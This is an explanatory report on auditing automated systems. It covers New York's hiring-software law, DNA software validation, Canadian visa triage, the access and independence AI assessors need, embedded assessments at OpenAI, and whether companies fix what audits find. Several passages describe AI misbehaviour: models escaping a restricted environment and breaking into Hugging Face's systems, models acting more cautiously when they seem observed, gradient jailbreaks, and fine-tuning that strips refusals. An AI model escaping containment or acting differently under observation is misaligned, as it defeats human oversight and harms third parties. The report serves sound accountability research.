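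The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring software. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. The calls served as a positive control, like a planted flaw in red teaming. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that three of 12 test calls got through and that the city received two real complaints in two years. With so few calls, the true share that gets through could be from about 5 to 57 per cent. Even at the top of that range, more than two in five complaints would not reach the department. The low number of recorded complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers are complying, especially as candidates rarely know that software has scored them.

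The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely, but declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

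### DNA software: compliant audits that set no limits

In New York, researchers had trouble finding the audits. A study of forensic software asks what an audit is worth when it exists and meets its standard. Probabilistic genotyping software helps crime laboratories interpret DNA from several people mixed together. Its output is a likelihood ratio, for example:

LR = Pr(DNA data if the suspect and two unknown people contributed) ÷ Pr(DNA data if three unknown people contributed)

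A ratio of 1,000 means the data are 1,000 times as likely if the suspect was a contributor. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say that 91 US laboratories use it and that it has featured in over 690,000 cases worldwide.

A US laboratory must test such software itself before using it in casework. ASB 018, a standard published by a forensic standards board in 2020, sets out what the test should include. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) compared the standard with the five test reports they could find in a public repository, all on versions of STRmix. They listed everything the standard says a laboratory "shall" do, read each requirement as permissively as its wording allowed, and concluded that all five reports could count as compliant. They then compared the reports with the standard's aims, as described in its text and an official factsheet.

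| | What the standard is meant to ensure | What it requires | What the laboratories did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst's part | Tests cover the software and its user together | "Include" an evaluation of user inputs | Two gave the software the correct number of contributors instead of an analyst's estimate |
| Acceptable results | The system meets specifications set in advance | "Address" accuracy and similar measures | Described results as "high" or "as expected" |
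| Amount of testing | Enough repeated tests to give robust results | "Sufficient" studies | Tested consistency between runs on one sample in one audit and eight in another |
| Limits on use | Laboratories know which samples the software can handle | No explicit limits | None set limits by type of sample |

The first row matters because analysts have to tell the software how many people's DNA is in a sample, and they often get it wrong. In one of the New York City medical examiner's audits, they underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and some of these errors led to results that favored excluding people who had contributed DNA. An audit that supplies the correct number therefore tests the software under conditions that don't exist in real cases.

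The missing specifications are a more basic problem. Maryland's state police found false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent and false negative rates of up to 16 per cent, and reported that the software had performed as expected. They had not said beforehand what rates would be too high, so a laboratory with twice as many errors could have reported the same conclusion and still complied. The audit therefore shows that someone ran tests and recorded the results, but not that the software works well enough to use as evidence.

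The lender could do the same with its scoring model. If a rule required it to "consider the effect of incorrect income data", it could enter a few wrong incomes, note that the scores changed and file the result. It would have complied without measuring how many good applicants it would refuse because of such errors.

Jin and colleagues looked for the weakest audit the standard's wording would allow, and an accreditation body might read that wording more strictly. They estimate that around 100 such reports exist, so the five they examined may not be typical. Three of the five predate the standard, and only Maryland's claims to follow it. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of evidence. The study didn't test whether STRmix gives accurate results. Its conclusion about the standard's wording doesn't depend on a representative sample, though, because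 a single inadequate audit that complies is enough to prove that the standard permits one.

### Canada: what visa applicants could not find out

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort applications for visitor visas. The department published an impact assessment of the software and a peer review by the National Research Council, a government research body. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares these documents with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

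The assessment rates the system at Level II, for moderate impact. It discloses that the software sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible, but that only officers refuse applications. Officers also further check applicants whom the software has found eligible. They don't see the sorting rules or the software's analysis, a restriction meant to keep the software from influencing their judgment. The peer review adds that the model is a decision tree. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

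That ease of explanation did little for applicants, because a decision tree can serve as its own explanation only for people who can see it. The assessment gives little detail about which facts the model uses, how it defines complexity or how the sorting affects an application's progress, and only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions call for a long answer. It describes bias tests, audit trails and records of when officials override the system, but many of these documents are not public.

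Das and colleagues collected about 3,200 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers closely read the three specifically about visitor visas, which made up about 5 per cent of the posts. Applicants used the forums to work out what the department wanted. One described a friend who had a four-hour stopover in Canada and declared C$1,500 for it. An officer refused him a transit visa for insufficient finances, without saying how much would have been enough. Others asked whether their nationality or a US visa would affect their chances. The assessment refers to testing for gender bias, but according to Das and colleagues it doesn't deal substantially with nationality or wealth.

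Applicants also wrote about waiting. Some saw the official processing time rise from around 210 days to over 390. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and didn't know whether to apply again now or wait a year. The assessment rates the system as having "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms, partly because only officers can refuse an application. That reasoning doesn't account for delay. Applicants the software puts in a slower group have no refusal to challenge, and may never learn that software sorted their applications.

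The Reddit posts cannot show that the software caused the problems they describe. People with problems are more likely to post, and the researchers couldn't tell how the system had treated any particular applicant. Officers also use a separate spreadsheet tool, Chinook, to summarise files, and immigration lawyers have linked it to generic refusals. The delays might have been longer without automated sorting. The comparison does show that a department can complete and publish the required assessment without answering the questions applicants most often ask.

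### Can a weak audit be worse than none?

Critics worry that inadequate audits like these lend credibility to poor systems, which they call "audit-washing". Courts, customers and job seekers usually can't examine software themselves, so they treat an audit as evidence. How much weight a pass deserves depends on how often unsound systems would also pass. Suppose 95 per cent of sound systems and 90 per cent of unsound ones would pass an audit. By the reasoning that Kaur applies to failed attacks, a pass should then raise the odds that a system is sound by a factor of only 1.06, so anyone who takes it as strong reassurance is worse informed than before the audit.

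The DNA case is the most direct evidence that this can happen. In *United States v. Anderson*, a federal court found that a genotyping program complied with the relevant standards, including the standards board's, and counted this in favour of admitting its results. Jin and colleagues argue that compliance with ASB 018 doesn't justify such confidence. But they didn't measure how often judges or juries are misled, and the court also considered other factors. In New York the danger seems smaller for now, since few employers publish an audit and few candidates could find one. The students viewed 17 to 19 web pages on average and often didn't find the documents.

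The reply is that even a limited duty creates records, which people can use for purposes the organisation didn't intend. The Comptroller's staff could identify 17 potential violations because employers had published their audits. Das and colleagues could dispute the "little to no impact" rating because the department had published it with its reasons. In *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston*, courts excluded genotyping results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratories had validated. The defence could not have cited that limit without the validation studies.

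Wright and colleagues criticize Local Law 144, but they think it may do the most good by making employers pause, measure their results and discuss whether they need the software. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. It is unclear whether this reduced discrimination, since human recruiters can be biased too.

The reply is convincing about records but less so about enforcement. Courts acted on the validated ranges, but the city declined to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller found. The reply also does not justify an audit too vague to be used to prove a failure. The sensible response to audit-washing is therefore to require more exact records and to stop treating the existence of an audit as a sign of quality.

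### Which design choices matter most?

The first issue is which systems a law covers, because an exemption that outsiders can't check weakens every other duty. Canada's directive applies even when software only helps an official decide, so the immigration department couldn't avoid an assessment by leaving refusals to officers. Wright and colleagues recommend a similarly broad law for hiring, covering any system that turns candidates' data into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it. This would burden some employers who barely look at the scores, and would remove one incentive to rely on them less, but it would make a missing audit much stronger evidence of non-compliance. New York City has a related problem with its own use of AI. City & State (2026) reports that the Comptroller found some of the city's risk assessments to be voluntary, and that the city relies on its agencies to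 report which AI tools they use.

Criteria can be clear without a single national pass mark. Jin and colleagues would let each laboratory choose its own threshold, as long as it stated the threshold before testing and recorded whether the software met it. They also want standards to specify who must do each task and the minimum it requires. New York's rules define the formula for the impact ratio precisely, but little else. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

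Wright and colleagues suggest adding a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. A ratio can be low for reasons other than discrimination, so it would be better to investigate tools that fall below the minimum than to ban them.

Publication works best when reports appear in one place and in a common format. Canada puts its assessments on a government portal, while New York leaves each employer to post its own. The laboratories' repository is voluntary, which helps explain why Jin and colleagues found only five reports in it. Compulsory publication can also lead organisations to withhold bad results, as New York's fines suggest. Wright and colleagues discuss a safe harbour that would protect employers from liability for publishing. It might produce more honest reports, but it could also deprive people suing over discrimination of useful evidence.

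Enforcement that relies on complaints works badly for hiring software, because candidates don't know how an employer weighed their scores. The Comptroller concluded that Local Law 144 lets the city investigate without a complaint, though Wright and colleagues thought it didn't. The department is now better placed to use that power. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under Sam Levine, who became commissioner early this year. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* says Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. A good start would be to ask a random sample of employers with no published audit what software they use and how they weigh the scores. The city would find some of the breaches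 and could estimate for the first time how many employers the law covers.

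## What access and independence does an assessor need?

A New York bias audit needs little more than records of which candidates the software selected. An assessor who wants to know whether a chatbot would help a fraudster, or whether its developer ignored warnings, needs more access, and the developer usually decides how much to give. The assessor must also be free to report the results.

### What each kind of access allows

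*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out which tests each kind of access permits. An assessor can combine the last kind in the table with any of the others.

| Access | What the assessor can do | Tests this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit inputs and read outputs | Test questions, manual attacks, attacks developed on other models |
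| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by that information |
| White-box | See all weights and internal activity, and retrain the model | Attacks guided by gradients, interpretability tools, fine-tuning |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, documents and internal test results | Checks on how the developer built and tested the model |

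A gradient measures how much a small change in each input would move the output. Suppose the lender's scoring model is a neural network with 50 inputs. A black-box assessor needs 51 queries to estimate the gradient for one applicant, one for her real record and one for each altered input. With white-box access, a single calculation gives the exact gradient. The difference is much larger for a language model, where an attacker could change any word to thousands of others. GCG, the attack that Wan and colleagues used to compare judges, uses gradients to produce strings of apparent gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to think of.

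Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid this training. An assessor who can fine-tune a model can therefore find out what it can do once it stops refusing. This matters most if someone might steal the weights, or if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model.

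Interpretability tools might also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Suppose an assessor worries that a chatbot flatters users by matching their politics. With black-box access, the assessor can only collect conversations and look for flattery. White-box access also allows the assessor to train a classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether a user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If no classifier can, the model probably has no information to base the flattery on. But a poor classifier could miss information that the model does have, and interpretability tools have had mixed results in tests on language models.

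Documents and data can reveal problems that testing the model would not. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. The lender's records might show that it trained its scoring model only on people whose applications it had approved, which would make the model's predictions about everyone else doubtful. Internal test results also let an assessor avoid repeating work and concentrate on what the developer missed.

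### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and their choice of inputs biases the result. They also can't study the parts of a system separately, so a filter that blocks most harmful replies may hide an unsafe model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying flaw. When a black-box test finds a failure, the result gives little indication of how to fix it.

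While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input-output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that human-written prompts are among the most effective attacks. AuditBench later provided further support for black-box testing, since its most successful tools needed no access to the model's internals.

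The case for wider access therefore depends on the claim an assessor has to check. Black-box access is enough to prove that the lender's chatbot can disclose a balance, or to compare approval rates for men and women. It provides much weaker support for a claim that a model has no dangerous abilities, and none for a claim about how the developer trained it. Casper and colleagues also want every audit report to state what access the assessor had, because readers need to know this to interpret a clean result.

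### The price of wider access

Developers worry that assessors will leak model weights or trade secrets. A leak could help competitors, and could harm the public if criminals got a powerful model without its safeguards. An interface could let assessors run white-box tests on the developer's computers without copying the weights, but it is hard to design. For example, if it reveals that a neuron's activity is 2 and that this activity multiplied by a weight is 0.6, anyone can work out that the weight is 0.3. Developers could also give assessors a mock model for developing tests, then run those tests on the real model themselves.

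Assessors can also work at the developer's offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this allows deeper access under stronger controls. Remote assessors need passwords or keys that attackers can steal, whereas assessors on site can use company laptops in a supervised room. Casper and colleagues point out that the risk from assessors is similar to one developers already accept from their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

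Legal risk is harder to remove. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that volunteers for a thorough assessment may likewise create evidence that others can use against it, a risk that a competitor can avoid by refusing. The same incentive may lead New York employers to hide poor audit results. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreed procedures for handling court demands, but they accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk because assessments are meant to reveal problems.

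Wider access also takes time and money. The developer has to vet and supervise the assessors, and its engineers have to explain their systems. Learning how those systems work can take up much of an assessor's time on a short visit.

### Four levels of assurance

If access varies so much, saying that a company has been audited means little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The paper concerns "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the most capable.

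| Level | What an auditor could conclude | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, relying heavily on information from the company | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | How the company as a whole manages its risks, with more private evidence and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The same, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Research and early pilots |
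| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | Research, then pilots |

Suppose a developer says it tests every model before its staff start using it. At AAL-1, an auditor might repeat the tests on one model and confirm the results, provided the developer had supplied the right version. At AAL-2, the auditor might compare the test records with records of which models the staff used, and interview some of the people involved. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would have to rule out the existence of a secret model that appeared in no records.

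Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. By this account, no audit can yet rule out serious deception by a frontier developer. They also propose that each audit finding should state the assumptions it depends on and expire when one of them stops being true, for example because the developer has changed the model.

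### Working inside the developer

Until recently, outside assessors mostly tested nearly finished models over the internet, shortly before release. In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI models escaped their restricted environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The argument is still sound, because a test just before release comes too late to prevent harm during development.

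In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer, with access to its systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees doing similar work. METR, an evaluation organisation, carried out the first such assessment at a frontier developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found several previously unknown weaknesses in how Anthropic monitored its internal AI agents.

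After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days on site but needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse. The AI agents that helped them used roughly $400,000 worth of computing and were often unreliable. The investigators also couldn't query the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly.

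Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and its assessors should settle in advance:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Any internal system or practice | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the limits on what they can do, and whether models behave as intended |
| How to gather information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as comparable employees |
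| How long to stay | A fixed period, until the work is done, or continuously | Continuously |
| When to assess | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms to agree | Access, security, independence, legal protection | All four, including protection from lawsuits over work within the agreed scope |
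| What to publish | Nothing, a statement that the assessment happened, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Where to take serious concerns | No set route, a senior employee, an oversight body, or the government | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

They prefer a continuous presence because developers change their internal systems so often that findings soon become outdated. Assessors who stay can also investigate an incident without first negotiating a contract. Other industries have similar arrangements. US regulators station at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present. But those inspectors work for the government and the companies can't send them away, whereas an AI developer that invites assessors voluntarily can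 let the agreement lapse.

Assessors who stay may also start to identify with the company. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects auditors to make friends with the staff and then find it hard to criticise them. But he also thinks auditors need access to people above all, because an auditor given a million documents and no guidance can get nothing done. The contact that informs assessors therefore also threatens their independence. Charnock et al. suggest rotating assessors, or having colleagues who don't work at the developer review the findings.

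### Who chooses and pays the assessor?

A company that chooses its own assessor can hire several and publish only a favourable report. Suppose a lender privately hires three auditors to assess an unsound credit-scoring model, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of passing it. The chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. The published report would therefore be far less reliable than it looked, even if every auditor were honest.

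Laws that require audits don't necessarily prevent this. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance, so developers choose their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees US accounting firms, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

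Hardly anyone defends fees that depend on a favourable result, but an assessor with a fixed fee may still soften a report in the hope of being hired again. The prospect of a job at the developer can have the same effect. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people who move between assessors and developers in either direction. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Assessors who take no money from the developer avoid the problem of fees, but they need other funding and still depend on the developer's goodwill for future access.

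### Who controls publication?

Developers have a legitimate reason to remove some details from a report, since explaining how to get round a safeguard could help attackers. But it is hard to stop them from removing embarrassing findings on the same grounds. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The assessor would keep editorial control and state whether the redactions affected the conclusions.

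They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication altogether but still require disclosure that the assessment took place. Suppose assessors examine ten developers and find serious weaknesses at four, three of which then block their reports. Only one of the seven published reports, or 14 per cent, would describe serious weaknesses, compared with a true share of 40 per cent. Because of the disclosure requirement, readers would at least know that three reports were missing and have reason to doubt the 14 per cent. An exit clause might persuade more developers to take part, but Charnock and colleagues leave it out of their recommendations and want guarantees that developers can't block findings.

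A developer may also refuse access to a system or dispute a finding during the assessment. Without an agreed procedure for resolving such disagreements, the team being assessed may decide the outcome. The recommended procedure is to take the disagreement to a senior employee, then to the board. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a government body for exceptional cases, though they acknowledge that this may deter developers from taking part while assessments remain voluntary.

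### OpenAI's terms and the researchers' demands

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company thinks outside assessments should work and includes excerpts from its contracts at the time. Assessors signed non-disclosure agreements, and one clause required OpenAI's written approval before they published anything. Another clause made the agreement's terms confidential, so assessors could not freely describe the restrictions on their work.

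OpenAI set out new principles in September 2026. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants outsiders to examine its "safety cases", which are structured arguments that it is managing the risks of an activity adequately. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports these arguments and whether staff followed the conditions in them. OpenAI says access should let assessors "reach their own conclusions about the effectiveness of our safeguards". Developers would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

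OpenAI wants assessors to test its safeguards with what it calls grey-box access. Casper and colleagues define grey-box access as excluding gradients and fine-tuning. That may be enough to estimate what an ordinary attacker could do through the public product, but it wouldn't reveal what someone could do with stolen weights.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with its first four embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the most detail about its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares Transluce's terms with the researchers' recommendations and OpenAI's earlier terms.

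| | Charnock and colleagues' recommendations | OpenAI's 2025 terms | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as comparable employees, with reasons for any refusal | Models ready for public use, with deeper access where a test needs it | A handful of models and selected records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Payment | None that depends on findings, and no significant commercial ties | OpenAI offers payment that never depends on results | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs |
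| Publication | The assessor controls the report; the developer has a narrow right to redact | OpenAI reviews and approves publications | Transluce controls the report; OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
| Disagreement | A senior safety employee, then the board or another oversight body | No procedure in the published excerpts | OpenAI's executives and a board-level safety committee |

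The new terms are clearly more open. Transluce can report which access requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, and the safety committee will receive the full report without redactions. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although risks before release were a main reason for embedding assessors. OpenAI must also approve the staff whom Transluce sends. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

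OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the agreements fall far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to interview staff. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to staff the company hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

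Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert human control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a condition that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that researchers at Nightingale think the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

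METR can set its own priorities within the training run it will examine. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work. That seems right by the usual test of whom an assessor answers to, even though Goodfire also plans to publish some findings.

### Can assessors keep up?

Even with ideal terms, there may not be enough people to do the work. Charnock and colleagues expect the few qualified organisations to take staff away from other research and testing. Chiodo tells Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Auditing a frontier developer would therefore require people with very rare skills, whom the developers also want to hire. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several specialist organisations could form a consortium for each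 audit.

There is also no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves, Krywko reports. He describes an August 2026 study in which Transluce changed only the identity of the person a model appeared to be talking to. Models tended to answer more cautiously when that person appeared to be an employee of an AI company, though the effects were small on average. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but this is no longer visible in newer models.

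Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real use doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Embedded assessors have a particular reason to worry that observation changes a model's behaviour, because the model may mistake an assessor using a company laptop for one of the developer's staff. They could check for this by repeating some tests under an ordinary customer's identity.

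## Do published findings lead to fixes?

Even an assessor who is free to publish usually can't make a developer fix anything. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center, examines whether AI companies act on what outsiders find.

The researchers collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers kept the 211 that were adverse, came from empirical work, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

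For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. They found no such response for 154 findings, or 86 per cent. They also documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

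Using developers' own frameworks strengthens the method, because a company can't easily dismiss a kind of hazard it has promised to manage. The classification still requires judgement, for instance about whether a new filter is a proportionate response to a jailbreak.

### What a missing response can mean

The 86 per cent is not the share of problems that companies left unrepaired. A fix counts only if the company announces it and credits the finding, so

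documented share = share fixed × share of fixes that the company documents and credits

Of the 179 problems, 25 (14 per cent) have a documented fix. The public record would look the same whether companies had fixed 14 per cent of the problems and documented every fix, or fixed 70 per cent and documented one fix in five.

Companies can have good reasons not to say publicly how they responded to a finding. Describing a repaired safeguard in detail may help attackers find other weaknesses. A developer may already have known about the problem, or have fixed it in a later model without recording who reported it first. It may also think the finding is wrong, although it could say so publicly. Some repairs are private by design, as when the UK's AI Security Institute passes its jailbreaks to OpenAI and the company reports back.

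The true figure could also be lower than 14 per cent, because a company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work. Confirming that a safeguard works requires a retest, preferably by someone other than the company.

The study is stronger evidence about accountability than about safety. A company that fixes a flaw without announcing the fix has made its product safer without becoming more accountable, and outsiders can't tell that company from one that ignored the report.

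Even less is known about whether companies act on their internal findings. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 survey of the auditing field by Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, reports that companies seldom disclose the results of internal audits or whether they carried out the recommendations. One exception is Amazon. News outlets reported in 2018 that it had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that the algorithm discriminated against women.

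### Gender Shades: an audit that companies answered

The best-known example of a published audit followed by fixes is Gender Shades, a February 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It tested three commercial products that classify faces as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose software is called Face++. The test photographs showed members of parliament, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of people with lighter and darker skin. All three products did worst on women with darker skin.

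The researchers followed a procedure from computer security. In December 2017 they sent the companies the paper without company names, which gave them time to respond. Two months later they published the results with the names. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The gap in the table is the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

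| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (named) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM (named) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

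The named companies improved a great deal, but the comparison can't show how much of that the audit caused. Estimating its effect would require subtracting the improvement at the unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, but Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for either. Both might have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Five companies is also a very small sample, and Kairos was a poor control because the researchers chose it for having engaged publicly with the original audit.

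Judging by other evidence, the audit probably at least brought the repairs forward. Microsoft and IBM both referred to it when they announced their updates. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had drawn attention to, by 18 to 30 percentage points. They barely fell for lighter-skinned men, but that means little because the products had already made hardly any errors on them.

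IBM's update also shows why someone else should check a company's account of its own fix. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the test, but the follow-up audit found 17 per cent. IBM had counted only the faces that its software classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. Both figures may be correct, but a customer whose program used every answer would have seen an error rate closer to 17 per cent.

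### Fixing what the audit measured

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports a broader test, run in October 2019 with photographs of 80 celebrities. Microsoft's accuracy at classifying gender now differed by only 0.25 percentage points between the best and worst groups, and Amazon's by 0.5. Amazon had released a new version in response to its own public audit, the 2018 follow-up. Clarifai, which no public audit had covered, had a gap of 19.1 points.

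The same products did much worse at estimating age. Microsoft's gap was 29.5 points and Amazon's was 29.1. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may only give companies an incentive to fix the tasks that auditors publicly examine. Their evidence is compatible with this but doesn't settle it, because they had no earlier age results to compare. Age may be harder to estimate. Clarifai, which hadn't been audited on either task, had a smaller gap on age than on gender.

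The concern applies beyond face analysis. If an auditor publishes the lender's approval rates for men and women, the lender has a reason to close that gap but little reason to check how it treats disabled applicants. Publishing the exact test makes the finding easier to act on, but the company also learns how little it needs to fix. An auditor can reduce this problem by withholding some test material. Buolamwini and Gebru had not shared their set of photographs with any company before the 2018 retest. But their paper gave enough information to rebuild the set, so Raji and Buolamwini accept that companies may have tuned their products to that test.

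Fixes can also cause harm. To address the weaknesses that Gender Shades had found, IBM built a new face dataset from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr. The photographers had licensed the pictures for public use, but neither they nor the people pictured had agreed to their use in a facial-recognition dataset. Raji and colleagues also question whether software should classify people's gender at all, since doing so excludes transgender and non-binary people even when error rates are equal. An accuracy audit doesn't cover that question, and a better score may make the product look more acceptable.

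In June 2020 IBM left the facial-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not allow police use until there was a federal law. Campaigners and politicians had cited the Gender Shades audit in calling for restrictions. But the companies acted after the mass protests against racism that summer, so the audit was at most one cause among several.

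The findings in Gender Shades were unusually easy to act on. The paper compared rivals on a single number, which gave each company a commercial reason not to come last, and the remedy also made the products more accurate overall. Jailbreaks reported by a red team are harder for a language-model developer to fix, because blocking one method leaves others available and a stricter filter may reject harmless requests.

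### Many tools for measuring, few for what comes before and after

Auditors have far more tools for measuring systems than for the rest of their work. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 390 tools for AI audits, counting guidebooks and checklists as well as software, and also draws on interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations.

| Purpose | Tools |
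|---|---|
| Setting and managing standards | 184 |
| Analysing performance, including fairness and explanations | 116 |
| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data independently | 42 |
| Advocacy for change | 13 |
| Getting access to data or models through the company | 12 |
| Communicating results | 2 |

The numbers add up to 412, presumably because some tools serve more than one purpose. Nearly three quarters are for setting standards or analysing performance. The largest group is made up of 75 statements of principle and similar documents, while only six tools help affected people take part in setting standards.

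A count of tools is a rough measure of need. Gender Shades reached the public through a newspaper article, a video and a website, none of which required special audit software. The count of only two communication tools may therefore exaggerate the shortage. The catalogue also covers mainly English-language tools from Western organisations, and the search ended in September 2023.

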